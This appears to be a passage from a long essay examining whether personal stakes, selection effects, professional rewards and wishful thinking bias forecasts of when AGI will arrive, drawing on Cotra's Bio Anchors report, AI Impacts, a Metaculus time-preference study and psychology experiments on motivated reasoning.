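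Cotra's model did have other weakly supported assumptions. One was that the algorithms of 2020 were roughly 300 times less efficient than the brain. Alexander's *Open Thread 422* (2026) passes on a reader's point about this figure. The reader, David Schneider-Joseph, noted that Cotra had supported it partly with comparisons between dialysis machines and kidneys, and between solar panels and leaves, which would have given a very similar answer twenty years earlier or later. Daniel Kokotajlo put his own values into Cotra's spreadsheet at the time and got a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky took this as a sign that people start with an intuition and then look for parameters to match it, but Kokotajlo replied that experimenting with the model had changed his intuitions.

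*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) objects to the whole method of Cotra's Bio Anchors report. Nematode worms account for over 90% of the computation in the report's evolutionary comparison, and the essay argues that a process that produces such an estimate deserves little trust elsewhere. In the first comment, someone wrote that a bureaucracy can assign a long report to a person who will "very sincerely" reach a conclusion that doesn't shock the bureaucracy. The bias would then come from the choice of author, and Cotra's own reasoning could be entirely honest.

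If social pressure made Cotra's forecast too late, it is hard to say whom she would have been trying to satisfy. Replying to Yudkowsky, a person who oversaw Open Philanthropy's AI risk work from 2016 to 2022 recalled that even a 10–50% chance of AGI by 2036 had seemed like a big bet on fast progress compared with what most people assumed. A forecaster who wanted to sound normal to economists or politicians in 2020 would probably have chosen a date much later than 2050. The pressure would have to have come from a smaller group that accepted 2050 but not 2030.

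The timing of the revisions is ambiguous too. Cotra moved her forecast earlier when short timelines were becoming more common around her, as we would expect if she were conforming. But she did so before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 made early dates far more respectable. Davidson's model gave earlier dates than Cotra's, and an engineer who worked on it said its basic argument was in place by December 2021.

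Cotra has described pressures in both directions. A large revision could make her earlier judgement look unreasonable, so she had an incentive to revise slowly. But most of her social group had accepted short timelines, which for many of them helped to justify a career devoted to AI risk. She constantly heard that her dates were too late and hardly ever that they were too early, although most economists and machine learning researchers would probably have thought them too early.

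Cotra's later forecasts have also been too cautious, for a less social reason. In January 2026 she predicted that by the end of the year AI would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a human expert 24 hours. By March she thought more than 100 hours was more likely, as she explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). She had used a rule of thumb that the task length doubles twice a year, while the trend since 2024 would have given about 43 hours. People outside Cotra's circle underestimated AI too. One reply to Yudkowsky points out that superforecasters expected even slower progress than Open Philanthropy's staff did.

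The evidence favours missing data and cautious extrapolation as the main causes, though social pressure may have added a few years. The original forecast also hasn't failed yet. In one reply to Yudkowsky, the writer defended a median of about 2050 for the event Cotra had actually defined, which was tenfold faster economic growth, and gave a personal median of about 2045. AI could match people at most intellectual work well before the economy grows that fast, doubling every two and a half years.

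### Which stakes favour late dates

People can forecast late AI timelines for reasons other than a personal stake. Researchers have overpromised before, and AI has been through "winters" in which funding and interest collapsed. Someone who gives this history a lot of weight will expect another slowdown, whether or not they would welcome one. A commenter on Alexander's article replied that people who predict the end of a trend have a worse record than people who predict its continuation, even though every trend eventually ends. The two sides disagree about which past cases resemble AI, and the side a person takes does not show what their motives are.

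Of the personal stakes, the wish for an ordinary future most clearly predicts late forecasts. A threatened career also predicts them when it leads to denial, but fear can lead to earlier forecasts instead. The belief that human thought is special predicts a lower estimated chance that AGI will ever arrive, but has little bearing on when people would expect it if it did.

Concern for reputation can push forecasts earlier or later, because it ties people to what they have already said. It would hold a well-known sceptic to a late date and someone who wrote a scenario set in 2027 to an early one. The wish to sound sensible can also push either way, since it favours whatever date the listeners already accept.

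## The view that knowledge, selection and rewards explain the difference

Suppose a survey finds that people whose careers depend on AI expect AGI fifteen years sooner than everyone else. Their forecasts may have led them to those careers, rather than the careers distorting their forecasts. A physics student who decided in 2019 that AGI would probably arrive by 2035 had a good reason to leave physics for AI. Because of that forecast, this person may now have a large personal stake in AI, including a job at an AI company, friends who work on the same problems and a strong sense of purpose.

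The former student has also spent seven years learning about AI. If the evidence favours early dates, people who study it closely should give earlier dates than people who don't. Closer study could also lead people to give later dates, since researchers see how often promising ideas fail.

Demis Hassabis was already running DeepMind in December 2018, when he and the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said AGI was nowhere close, according to a news headline. By 2026, as Kanchwala reported, Hassabis expected it within two to three years. His career depended on AI at both times, so that stake alone cannot explain the change. AI's progress since 2018 is a more obvious explanation, although people who predict AGI soon can also get more money and attention than they could then.

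A stake that someone acquired because of a forecast can later bias them toward keeping that forecast. The former student would now have something to lose by concluding that AGI will arrive in 2070. Bias is therefore possible even when the forecast came first, but because forecasts can create stakes, a link between stakes and early dates is weak evidence of bias.

### Motives that fit any forecast

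A critic can easily find a motive for almost any forecast. If a researcher at an AI company says 2028, the critic can say that the company wants investors, and if the researcher says 2050, that it wants to keep regulators calm.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum objected to motivated reasoning as an explanation for why experts and superforecasters disagreed in a survey about AI risk. The commenter argued that AI developers might gain by exaggerating the risk, but might also gain by playing it down, because that protects their profits and their image as builders of fantastic technology. The commenter added that the same explanation would work just as well for nuclear war or climate change. They accepted that motivated reasoning exists and might explain part of the disagreement, but wanted further evidence.

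Bayes' rule shows why such explanations carry so little information. Suppose a critic thinks there is a 30% chance that a forecaster is biased, and then thinks of a plausible motive. If the critic could find a motive for 95% of both biased and unbiased forecasters, the chance stays at 30%. If the critic could find one for 95% of biased forecasters but only half of unbiased ones, the chance rises to about 45%.

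The objection is much weaker against someone who states in advance which motive matters, whom it affects and in which direction. The Maes-Garreau law, for example, links the dates people predict to their remaining years of life, so it could be checked against forecasters' ages.

Selection and professional rewards can also explain why forecasts are early or late. People who expect AGI in 2100 may choose other careers, and a professor may be rewarded for scepticism. These explanations need the same scrutiny, but the size of their effects is easier to predict.

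### How selection produces early dates

*Selection bias from optimistic experts*, by AI Impacts, argues that a person's forecast depends partly on what they know about AI and partly on other things, such as general optimism. On this account, optimists are more likely to become AI researchers, and the most optimistic researchers are more likely to specialise in AGI. Experts should therefore give earlier dates than randomly chosen people with the same knowledge would. The argument applies only to forecasts based on personal judgement, but most AI forecasts are.

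A simple model shows how large this effect could be. Assume that everyone knows the same facts about AI and that their dates differ only because of optimism. The dates follow a normal distribution with an average of 2055 and a standard deviation of 10 years. If the most optimistic tenth enter the field, everyone in it expects AGI before about 2042. Their average date is earlier than the population's by

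10 years × 0.1755 / 0.1 ≈ 17.5 years

Here 0.1755 is the height of the standard normal curve at the cutoff, and 0.1 is the share of people who enter the field. The average forecast is therefore about 2037 in the field and about 2057 among everyone else. The averages differ by almost twenty years even though nobody has reasoned badly or changed their mind.

A second round of selection adds to this effect if the most optimistic tenth of the field specialise in AGI. Their average predicted date is then about 27 years earlier than the population's and 10 years earlier than their colleagues'. AI Impacts reports a gap of roughly two decades between AGI specialists and other AI researchers, so either optimism varies about twice as much as the model assumes or something else contributes.

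Optimism also has less influence on who enters the field than it does in the model. People choose careers for the salary, because they are good at mathematics, or because they met an inspiring teacher. If the correlation between optimism and whatever decides entry is only 0.3, the shift falls to 0.3 × 17.5, or about five years.

Selection distorts an overall average only when some groups supply more forecasts than their share of the population. AI Impacts found that 80% of the surveys it had recorded were aimed at AI or AGI researchers. Such researchers also made 29 of the 41 public statements since 2000 in a collection of AI forecasts. In the model, the average forecast in a sample drawn 80% from the field would be nearly 14 years earlier than the average for the whole population.

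AI Impacts concluded that experts' dates were probably too early, perhaps by decades. But it acknowledged that expertise could explain the gaps between groups, in which case the experts' dates might be better. The conclusion also depends on a well-informed outsider being about right. Todd found that almost everyone had underestimated 18 months of AI progress, which counts against that assumption. A group can be unusually optimistic and still be closer to the truth than the population it came from.

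Selection can produce overoptimism even among people who don't have optimistic personalities. Van den Steen (2004), in *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)*, showed that rational people who start with different beliefs tend to be too optimistic about their own chances of success. Someone who chooses the option that seems most likely to succeed will more often pick one whose chances they overestimate than one whose chances they underestimate.

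Suppose a student is considering careers in AI, fusion and gene therapy, and each field has a 30% chance of a major breakthrough within twenty years. The student guesses 40% for AI, 30% for fusion and 20% for gene therapy. These guesses are right on average, but the student goes into AI, the one field they overrate. A classmate who makes the opposite mistakes goes into gene therapy. Both will seem optimistic in a survey that asks them only about their own fields, but if it asks both about all three, their errors will cancel out and the results will show no bias.

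Learning more might not correct the problem. *Overconfidence by Bayesian Rational Agents* describes how people who try to weigh evidence correctly still give too much weight to information they think is more precise than it is. It finds that this makes them too sure of their estimates, and that the effect tends to grow as they get more data. A forecaster with this problem would have too narrow a range of dates, but the range could be centred too early or too late.

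### Selection by employers

Employers can add to the selection if they prefer staff with short timelines. Commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum argued about this over the research group Epoch AI, after a former employee co-founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate labour. Some people wanted AI forecasting organisations to avoid hiring anyone who might later use the experience to speed up AI.

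One commenter objected that an organisation that hires only people committed to short timelines will produce forecasts that repeat those views. The commenter pointed out that one of Mechanize's founders thought AGI was 30 to 40 years away. Another participant denied wanting to hire by timeline and proposed recruiting people with varied forecasts who agreed on what would count as a harmful conflict of interest. The first commenter replied that a rule strong enough to prevent start-ups like Mechanize would also put off non-conformists.

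The discussion doesn't show that any employer hires this way, but the effect would be large if one did. Suppose five equally able applicants have median dates of 2030, 2035, 2040, 2055 and 2070, which average 2046. An employer who rejected anyone with a date after 2045 would keep three people, whose average is 2035. If the employer then published its staff's average forecast, the date would be eleven years earlier because of its hiring policy.

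Such selection can also reinforce itself. A writer on the same forum describes how people who feel a strong sense of urgency join AI safety, become senior and give grants to research that fits their view, which newcomers then adopt. The writer bases this on impressions from several years of contact with the field. Someone who works on AI safety replied that the description might fit the effective altruist part of the field, but that people in the wider community were more cautious and also worried about many other problems.

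### Professional rewards and "The AI Timelines Scam"

Professional rewards such as money, jobs and attention can influence people who do not care when AGI arrives. These rewards can also change what people say without changing what they think. For example, an employee who would lose their job for forecasting a later date has a reason to keep quiet, whatever they believe or hope.

Jessica Taylor, a former AI safety researcher, argued in her 2019 essay *The AI Timelines Scam* that such rewards were pushing forecasts earlier. Funders are more likely to support a project if its leader is optimistic, and an AI project looks more valuable if advanced AI is close. One of Taylor's examples was the Human Brain Project. Its founder, Henry Markram, predicted in 2009 that it would simulate a human brain by 2019, and the project received €1.3 billion from the European Union. According to Taylor, many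 people considered it a failure by 2013.

Taylor also thought that fear of rivals could attract money. In 1982 Japan began its Fifth Generation project, which tried to create AI with computers that performed many logical operations at once. The project is now widely considered a failure, but Taylor argued that people elsewhere had used the threat of falling behind to justify more AI development. Taylor heard a similar argument in discussions of AI risk, where people said they had to build AGI first because others would not make it safe.

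The essay also described how AI researchers treated critics. Researchers shunned Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who argued in 1965 that the AI methods of the time were inadequate. Taylor saw a milder version of this in the hostile replies to Gary Marcus, a critic of deep learning. Zachary Lipton, an AI professor whom Taylor quoted, replied that the quotation lacked context. Lipton was considerably more sceptical of near-term AGI than Marcus, who he thought sometimes spoke optimistically about it.

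The blogger Scott Alexander replied that businesses were probably too optimistic about AI, but this did not make short timelines wrong. Most of the people he knew who promoted short timelines worked at nonprofits. He also thought Taylor could have written an equally convincing essay about bias towards long timelines. If so, readers should not change their minds because of the one Taylor did write. He suggested a more systematic test, such as asking AI researchers what they would feel uncomfortable saying.

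Alexander also objected to calling honest but unconsciously biased reasoning a "scam" or a "lie". In *Against Lie Inflation*, he argued that "lie" should mean a statement the speaker knows to be false. If the word covers unconscious bias too, it no longer separates deception from ordinary human error.

Taylor denied that an equally strong essay could be written about long timelines, and compared the situation to a court. Judges hear cases even though lawyers can argue for anything, because some cases turn out stronger than others. Even if someone did find pressures towards late dates, the pressures towards early ones would still exist.

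That is true, but the net bias depends on which pressures are stronger, and other people in the discussion described strong pressures toward long timelines. One wrote that long timelines were the dominant view among AI researchers, who associated short ones with hype and feared losing funding if a bubble burst. Another pointed out that researchers can get most of the rewards without predicting an early date. They can say that AGI is very far away but that narrower uses of AI will be profound, which makes their work sound important and avoids difficult questions about AGI.

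About six years later, one participant in the discussion admitted to having been far too pessimistic about AI's practical and economic effects. Whatever their incentives, the "AI boosters" had been right that people underrated AI in 2019. Taylor had good evidence that some rewards favoured early dates, but had not measured how much those rewards changed anyone's forecast.

### The reward for being right early

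In *Time preference effects in forecasting*, Hoga and Lehmann (2026) tried to measure how one kind of reward affects forecasts. Most people would rather have a reward now than later. If an event can happen at any time, and forecasters get their reward as soon as it does, they have a reason to exaggerate the chance that it will happen. Hoga and Lehmann call this a time-preference effect. Forecasters don't have to want the event itself, so the effect could apply to forecasts of volcanic eruptions as much as to forecasts of AI.

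Imagine that a website asks in January 2027 whether an AI system will pass a certain test before 2029. A forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that it will pass in 2027 and another 20% chance that it will pass in 2028. The true probability *p* that it will pass before 2029 is 0.4, and the probability *q* that it will pass in 2027 is 0.2. The website uses the Brier score and gives points at the end of 2027 if the system has passed by then, or otherwise at the end of 2028. The forecaster values points 1 + *r* times as much if they come a year sooner, where *r* is the discount rate.

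If the forecaster reports a probability *f*, the possible results are:

| Result | Chance | Penalty | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes in 2027 | *q* | (1 − *f*)² | 1 + *r* |
| Passes in 2028 | *p* − *q* | (1 − *f*)² | 1 |
| Does not pass before 2029 | 1 − *p* | *f*² | 1 |

Multiplying across each row and adding the results gives the expected penalty as the forecaster feels it:

(*p* + *qr*)(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*²

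This is smallest where its derivative is zero, which means that

(*p* + *qr*)(1 − *f*) = (1 − *p*)*f*

and therefore

*f* = (*p* + *qr*) / (1 + *qr*)

If *r* is 0.5, the best report is 0.5 / 1.1, or about 0.45, although the forecaster believes the probability is 0.4. The exaggeration disappears if the forecaster is perfectly patient, if the event cannot happen early, or if the website gives out all the points on a fixed date.

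With these numbers, exaggerating lowers the forecaster's expected penalty only from 0.276 to 0.273, about 1%. Few people would notice such a small advantage and work out how to exploit it, though they might learn from experience that high forecasts sometimes bring quick rewards.

The incentive reverses when a question can be settled early only if the event becomes impossible. A team can be knocked out of the World Cup weeks before the final but can't win it until then, so an impatient forecaster has an incentive to understate its chances. If a question can be settled early either way, the direction of the incentive depends on which early result is more likely.

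Hoga and Lehmann extended the model to forecasts that give a probability for every possible date. An impatient forecaster should shift probability from later dates to earlier ones. Suppose a forecaster believes AGI will arrive within 20 years and is equally likely to come at any time in that period. The honest median is 10 years away, but if the forecaster discounts future rewards at 5% a year, the best median to report is about 7.6 years away.

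That calculation assumes a formal score at the moment AGI arrives. Most public forecasters aren't scored this way, but Hoga and Lehmann think reputation can work similarly. A person who says AGI will probably arrive before 2040 could look insightful as early as 2028 but can't be proven wrong until 2040. This favours giving high probabilities to distant deadlines more than to very early ones, because someone who confidently predicts AGI before 2028 could be publicly wrong within about a year.

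### The test on Metaculus

Hoga and Lehmann tested their model with data from Metaculus, a forecasting platform that awards reputation points soon after a question's answer is known. They sorted its yes-or-no questions by hand. In 775 of them, the answer would come at a fixed date; one was whether Republicans would control the US Senate after the 2022 election. Another 798 could be settled early, but only if the event happened; one was whether Ukraine would cut the land bridge between Crimea and Russia before 2024.

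The main analysis covered 202 forecasters who had each made at least 80 forecasts of both kinds, on at least 40 questions of each. If impatience affected them, the same people should give higher probabilities on open-timing questions than on equally likely events with a fixed date. Hoga and Lehmann's fitted model implies these average forecasts:

| How often the events happened | Average forecast, fixed date | Average forecast, open timing |
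|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.1% | 15.1% |
| 30% | 32.9% | 36.4% |
| 50% | 51.6% | 57.7% |
| 70% | 70.4% | 79.1% |

The fixed-date forecasts were close to how often the events happened, while the open-timing forecasts were too high. The gap is small for unlikely events and grows to almost nine percentage points for events that happened 70% of the time. The model fits straight lines, so it becomes unreliable at high probabilities. For open-timing events that happened 90% of the time, it gives an average forecast of just over 100%, which is impossible.

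The two sets of questions also differed in other ways, which could have produced the gap. About a quarter of the fixed-date forecasts concerned elections, compared with 3% of the open-timing ones, while technology was more common among the open-timing forecasts. If people are too optimistic about technology, that alone would make their open-timing forecasts look worse. To make the mix of topics similar, Hoga and Lehmann gave more weight to forecasts on topics that were unusual for their type of question, but this barely changed the gap.

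Different kinds of people might also have chosen different kinds of questions, so Hoga and Lehmann compared each forecaster's open-timing forecasts with the same person's fixed-date forecasts. People also often updated their forecasts, so a single event could count many times. The gap remained when the analysis included only each person's first forecast on a question, or only the last.

They also left out 35 questions whose deadlines fell after August 2024, when they collected the data. Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, explains why. One question, whether the Taliban would capture the presidential palace in Kabul by September 2026, had an answer in 2024 only because the event had already happened. Similar questions about events that had not happened were still open, so they were missing from the data. Including the 35 questions would therefore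 have made forecasts look too low. These questions were only 1.7% of the total, but Lehmann found that they raised the observed frequency of events by about 1.5 percentage points. The same problem would affect anyone who judged long-term AI forecasts only by milestones AI had already reached.

These checks make it likely that open timing itself raises forecasts, but they don't show that impatience is the reason. Hoga and Lehmann acknowledge that a cognitive bias connected with open-timing events would produce the same result. They doubt this explanation because of 197 questions that could be settled early only if the event became impossible. On these, forecasts tended to be too low, as their model predicts. This pattern was less clear, though, and most of the questions were about sports and other competitions.

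This evidence counts against a general tendency to overestimate the chance of whatever a question asks about, but it is weaker evidence against a tendency to expect change too soon. Someone who overestimates the chance that a government will fall this year will also underestimate the chance that it will survive, so the direction of the error depends on which outcome the question asks about. A forecaster who hoped for early AGI would show the same pattern on questions about AI.

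The size of the gap is another reason for caution. The formula for *f* also holds for the logarithmic score that Metaculus uses, so we can use it to calculate how impatient forecasters would have to be to produce the gap. Suppose that their fixed-date forecasts show what they would honestly say, and that every open-timing event that happened came early. Forecasters would then have to value an early reward about 17% more than a late one for events with a 30% frequency, and about 59% more for events with a 70% frequency. That is a lot of impatience for reputation points over a few months, since half of the forecasts looked less than 118 days ahead. Time preference may well explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it, especially for likely events.

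The study contains little direct evidence about AI timelines, since only 2% of the fixed-date forecasts and 3% of the open-timing ones were about AI. Most questions were short-term because the researchers could use only those whose deadlines had passed. They expect the effect to be stronger over longer periods, where the gap between an early reward and a late one is larger. But a forecaster asked about AGI in 2050 may hardly think about a reward decades away, and care more about how people react when they hear the forecast.

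## Whether wishes and identities change predictions in experiments

The arguments for an early or a late bias both depend on the premise that a personal stake can change how people judge ambiguous evidence. Psychologists have tested this since the 1950s, mostly with card games, sport and politics.

A link between people's hopes and their predictions doesn't show which caused the other. Before the US presidential election of 1932, 93% of Roosevelt's supporters expected him to win, and 73% of Hoover's supporters expected Hoover to win. Hope may have raised both figures, but some voters may have backed a candidate because they expected him to win. Krizan and Windschitl (2007), in *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism*, therefore reviewed only studies in which researchers varied what participants wanted and participants had no control over the outcome. They found 17 reports.

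### Card games and small prizes

In a 1951 experiment, children drew cards from packs after hearing what share of each pack were picture cards. A picture card won a point with some packs and lost a point with others. When only one card in ten was a picture, almost half of the children expected to draw one if it would win a point, and none did if it would lose one. Adults showed a much smaller effect. In a 1953 version, undergraduates predicted the marked card 61% of the time when it won points and 48% of the time when it lost them.

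Krizan and Windschitl combined 12 samples of adults, totaling 841 people, who made yes-or-no predictions in games of chance. The odds that someone predicted an outcome were 2.26 times as high if they wanted it (95% confidence interval 1.89 to 2.71). That is roughly the difference between 60% and 40% of people predicting it. Asking or paying people to be accurate made little difference.

The effect vanished when researchers asked for a probability or a confidence rating instead. Across nine samples and 286 people, wanting an outcome raised its judged likelihood by 0.01 standard deviations (−0.10 to 0.12). *The Elusive Wishful Thinking Effect* (Bar-Hillel and Budescu, 1995) reported several of these null results. Participants saw a two-coloured grid or a jar of coloured beads and estimated how likely a random draw was to produce one of the colours. They gave no higher probabilities when that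 colour would win them money than when it would lose them money. In two of the four experiments, their estimates were slightly lower when it would win them money.

One explanation is that someone who knows half the cards are marked can answer "50%", but a yes-or-no question has no such obvious answer, so people may choose the outcome they hope for. Consistent with this, the effect on predictions looked largest when the true chance was 50%, although the differences between probabilities were not statistically significant. People can answer this way without believing anything false. A forecaster who thinks there is a 50% chance of AGI before 2035 might likewise say "yes, I expect it" in an interview and write 50% in a survey.

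Real events rarely come with a known probability that people can repeat as their estimate. For contests and other realistic events, Krizan and Windschitl found that wishes had a small effect on people's probability estimates, 0.20 standard deviations (0.08 to 0.31), in five samples with 409 people. Two more experiments found no significant effect but did not report enough detail for Krizan and Windschitl to include them.

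Individual results varied widely. When a researcher put people into dart-throwing teams, they rated their own side's chances 3 to 10 percentage points higher than their opponents did. Bar-Hillel and Budescu found a slight effect when people stood to get a ticket for a $75 lottery if one of two contestants in a story succeeded. They found none when the ticket depended on how far the Dow Jones share index moved in a week, but they had also promised $20 to the most accurate person, which may have suppressed wishful thinking. In Krizan and Windschitl's own trivia contest, people were too optimistic about their teammate in easy categories and too pessimistic in hard ones, so there was no overall bias towards optimism.

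An experiment by William Klein in 1999 resembles AI forecasting more closely, because it varied the evidence as well as the wish. Participants would win $15 if a particular one of two contestants did better at estimating numbers of dots over ten rounds. Their wishes had no effect on their predictions when they had no information about the contest. Participants who first learned who had won the opening round rated that contestant's chances higher if they wanted that contestant to win. Wishes may therefore affect predictions only when people have some evidence to interpret, and a new AI model's benchmark score could play the same role as the opening round. However, participants believed they had already beaten their preferred contestant at the same task, which may have affected their judgement of that contestant's ability.

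### Football fans over a whole season

Massey, Simmons and Armor (2011) objected in *Hope Over Experience* that a prize of a few dollars may be too small to create a strong wish, so they studied fans of American professional football, who already cared who won. Before each week of the 2008 season, they asked fans to predict the winner and margin of every game. They analyzed responses from the 386 people who completed at least 14 of the 17 weekly surveys. Each week a fan could earn $3.50, minus 25 cents for every point of average error, and the most accurate fan won a $50 gift card.

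The fans predicted a win for their favourite team in 69% of its games, but these teams won only half. Some fans may have chosen strong teams or known more about their own. After Massey and colleagues adjusted for team strength, familiarity and the bookmakers' forecasts, fans were still 16 percentage points more likely to predict a win for a team if it was their favourite.

The bias was largest when the outcome was most uncertain. When bookmakers gave a team a 50% chance, about 70% of its fans picked it to win. Some of them may have been breaking a tie, as in the card games. But fans also predicted margins too favourable to their teams, which is harder to explain as tie-breaking.

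Four months of results did not reduce the bias. The fans still expected their favourite team to win too many games, although they became better at telling which games it would win. The margins they predicted did not show this improvement.

Nobody assigned these fans their teams, so the study is not a true experiment. Half of the fans rated each week how much they wanted a win, and they were more likely to predict one in weeks when they wanted it more. But they gave these ratings after making their predictions, so expecting a win could have made them want it more. Loyalty is another possible explanation, because a fan might refuse to predict a defeat that they privately expected. Refusing would have cost them little, since the average fan earned only about $10 all season. Massey and colleagues considered loyalty less likely because the bias extended to teams that fans merely liked and faded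 when a game was very one-sided.

Assigning the wish at random avoids these problems but usually makes the wish weaker. In *Predicting World Cup Results*, Bar-Hillel, Budescu and Amar (2008) promised people money if a randomly chosen team won its next match. According to Massey and colleagues, Bar-Hillel's team again concluded that the bias was elusive.

### Plans that people have already made

An AI researcher's stake often comes from choices they have built their life around. Bastardi, Uhlmann and Ross (2011), in *Wishful Thinking*, studied a similar stake in 36 would-be parents, all of whom believed that home care was better for children than day care. Half planned to use only home care, while the other half expected to use day care and so had a reason to hope they were wrong.

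All participants read about two invented studies with opposite results. In one, researchers had randomly assigned children to day care or home care; in the other, they had compared statistically similar children. Participants who planned to use day care had a higher opinion of the second method when its results favoured day care than when they favoured home care. Those who planned to use home care showed the opposite tendency, but it fell just short of statistical significance.

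Participants rated their beliefs on a scale from 1 (day care far superior) to 9 (home care far superior).

| Planned childcare | Average belief before | Average belief after |
|---|---|---|
| Day care | 7.72 | 4.89 |
| Home care | 7.89 | 7.17 |

Those who planned to use day care changed their views almost four times as much as the other group, and ended up thinking the two kinds of care were about equal. The difference between the groups' shifts was very large, about 1.2 standard deviations, but small studies with striking results often overestimate the effect. Participants also chose their own plans, so those who expected to use day care may have held their original belief less firmly, even though they gave it nearly the same score. Bastardi and colleagues called for tests in other areas.

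Business owners have similar reasons to believe in their choices. For *Entrepreneurs' Perceived Chances for Success*, Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg (1988) surveyed 2,994 Americans who had recently started or taken over a business. On average, the owners gave their own business an 8.1 in 10 chance of success and similar businesses 5.9 in 10; 33% gave their own business 10 in 10. Earlier studies had found that half or more of new businesses closed or changed hands within about five years.

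Experience, education and other signs of good preparation explained only about 1% of the variation in the odds of success the owners gave themselves. Cooper and colleagues suggested that people exaggerate the merits of an option once they have chosen it. But they surveyed the owners only after that choice, typically about a year later. People who overrated an idea from the start would also have been more likely to act on it, which is the selection effect Van den Steen described.

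The owners could also influence the outcome, and half of them worked at least 60 hours a week. Wanting to succeed can therefore be a good reason to expect success. This is also true of AGI to some extent, though few people could change its arrival date much on their own.

### Identity and numerical skill

Group loyalty could distort a forecast even if the forecaster has no preference about when AI arrives. *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2017) tested how loyalty affects people's reading of data and whether skilled reasoners are more biased. The second question matters here because many AI forecasters are good with numbers.

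In a 2013 study, 1,111 American adults took a test of numeracy, meaning the ability and inclination to reason with numbers, and answered questions about their party and ideology. Each person then saw one table of invented results, either about a cream for skin rashes or about a ban on carrying concealed handguns. The table below uses numbers that *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* gives to explain the task.

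| | Crime rose | Crime fell |
|---|---|---|
| Cities with gun control | 223 | 75 |
| Cities without gun control | 107 | 21 |

Kahan and colleagues showed participants a table of crime figures for cities with and without gun control. In one version, the cities with gun control did better, because crime rose in 75% of them and in 84% of those without. Seeing this requires comparing proportions. At a glance, gun control seems to have failed, because crime rose in 223 of the cities that had it and fell in only 75. For some participants, the researchers swapped the column headings so that the same numbers supported the opposite conclusion.

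They compared two explanations for political disagreement about evidence. If people disagree because they misunderstand data, the gap between liberals and conservatives should shrink as numeracy rises. If people use their abilities to protect their standing in a group, the gap should grow, because numerate people are better at finding the flaw in an unwelcome first impression but might not look for one when the impression suits them.

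Of the participants, 59% got the task wrong. Numerate people did better on the skin cream problem, and politics made no difference there. On the gun ban problem, highly numerate people were 45 percentage points more likely to find the right answer if it suited their politics. For less numerate people, the gap was 25 points. The difference between those gaps was 20 points, with a margin of error of 16 points.

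Most attempts to replicate the increase have failed. Persson, Andersson and colleagues (2021) repeated the test in *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy*, after registering their plan in advance. In *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (2022), three of these researchers and Maguire describe the replication as finding no evidence for the pattern. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) class its results as mixed in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*. Of the ten independent studies they list, one replicated the original finding, six failed to, and three had mixed results.

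Kahan and Peters had argued that the failures might come from small or unrepresentative samples. Stagnaro and colleagues therefore recruited 2,355 people from a panel that represents the US population, and checked with one of the original researchers that the panel was suitable. They kept the original numbers but applied them to five political topics, including gun control, immigration and taxes.

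People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the right answer suited their politics, and this gap was no larger among the more numerate. On gun control alone, the gap appeared to shrink with numeracy, from 19 points among people with below-average numeracy to 2 points, too small to distinguish from zero, among the rest.

This leaves little support for the claim that skilled reasoners are more biased, though across the five topics they were not clearly less biased either. *Motivated reasoning about climate change and the influence of Numeracy* also found that people favoured results that matched their attitudes, but was inconclusive on whether numeracy changed this. An AI researcher's mathematical ability is therefore no reason to suspect their forecast of unusual bias, but it doesn't rule out bias either. None of these studies tested experts on their own subject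 or asked for a forecast.

The 9-point gap might also come partly from what people already believed about each topic. The gap was still 8 points after Stagnaro and colleagues adjusted for those beliefs, but motives are difficult to separate from prior beliefs.

### When a forecast fails

Failed forecasts could correct a bias if people accept that the forecasts failed. The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied how political experts respond to such failures. Massey and colleagues cite a 1998 paper of his for the finding that people convince themselves their predictions were "almost right". Its title includes the phrase "I was not almost wrong but I was almost right", which describes a double standard, since anyone who gives a narrow failure some credit should also take some away from a narrow success.

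When a predicted date for AGI passes, the easiest excuse is that AGI is still coming and the forecast was a few years off. That may be true, but a forecaster can repeat the excuse for as long as AGI has not arrived. It would be more convincing from a forecaster who also admits when an accurate forecast was partly luck.

*When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, describes a group led by Dorothy Martin. In 1954 she predicted a catastrophic flood and told her followers that flying saucers would rescue them. According to the book, when neither the flood nor the saucers came, the group believed more strongly than before and began recruiting. The book helped establish the theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people change their beliefs to reduce the discomfort of a contradiction.

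In *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, Kelly (2025) disputes nearly all of this. Kelly used press reports from the time, evidence about the members' later lives, and Festinger's papers at the University of Michigan, which became available in early 2025, according to the history site Bunk. Kelly concludes that Martin took back her claims, the group broke up and its recruiting stopped.

Kelly also found that the researchers had fabricated psychic messages and manipulated the group. Riecken gained high status in it as "Brother Henry" and later admitted he had "precipitated" the main events. Even if the book had described the members' behaviour accurately, it could not show what they would have done without the researchers.

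In a passage quoted on the blog Skeptophilia, Kelly adds that scholars who watched other groups after a failed apocalypse generally did not see what Festinger had described. *Did Leon Festinger commit some sort of research fraud?* (SocraticGadfly, 2025) quotes a report in The Debrief that some people still doubt that Kelly's paper overturns the wider research. Laboratory experiments also support dissonance theory, and they do not depend on Martin's group. But the book is now poor evidence that AI forecasters would become more committed to a date after it passed.

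### How far the results apply to AI dates

AI forecasts lack some of the checks that may limit wishful thinking in a laboratory. No one can work out the true chance of AGI by 2040 by counting, as they could with beads in a jar. Krizan and Windschitl also suggest that people restrain their optimism when they expect to learn soon whether they were right. This should limit optimism much more in a forecast of AGI before 2028 than in one of AGI in 2050.

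The experiments give only a very rough idea of how large the bias might be. Suppose that forecasters all hope for early AGI, and that their median dates have a standard deviation of 15 years. If the average effect for realistic events, 0.20 standard deviations, applied to dates, it would make their forecasts 0.20 × 15 = 3 years too early. But the effects in the individual experiments behind that average ranged from −0.21 standard deviations, in the trivia contest, to 1.30, in one of the dart games. The forecasts would then be anything from about 3 years too late to almost 20 years too early. An effect on the predicted chance of winning at darts may also not translate into years at all.

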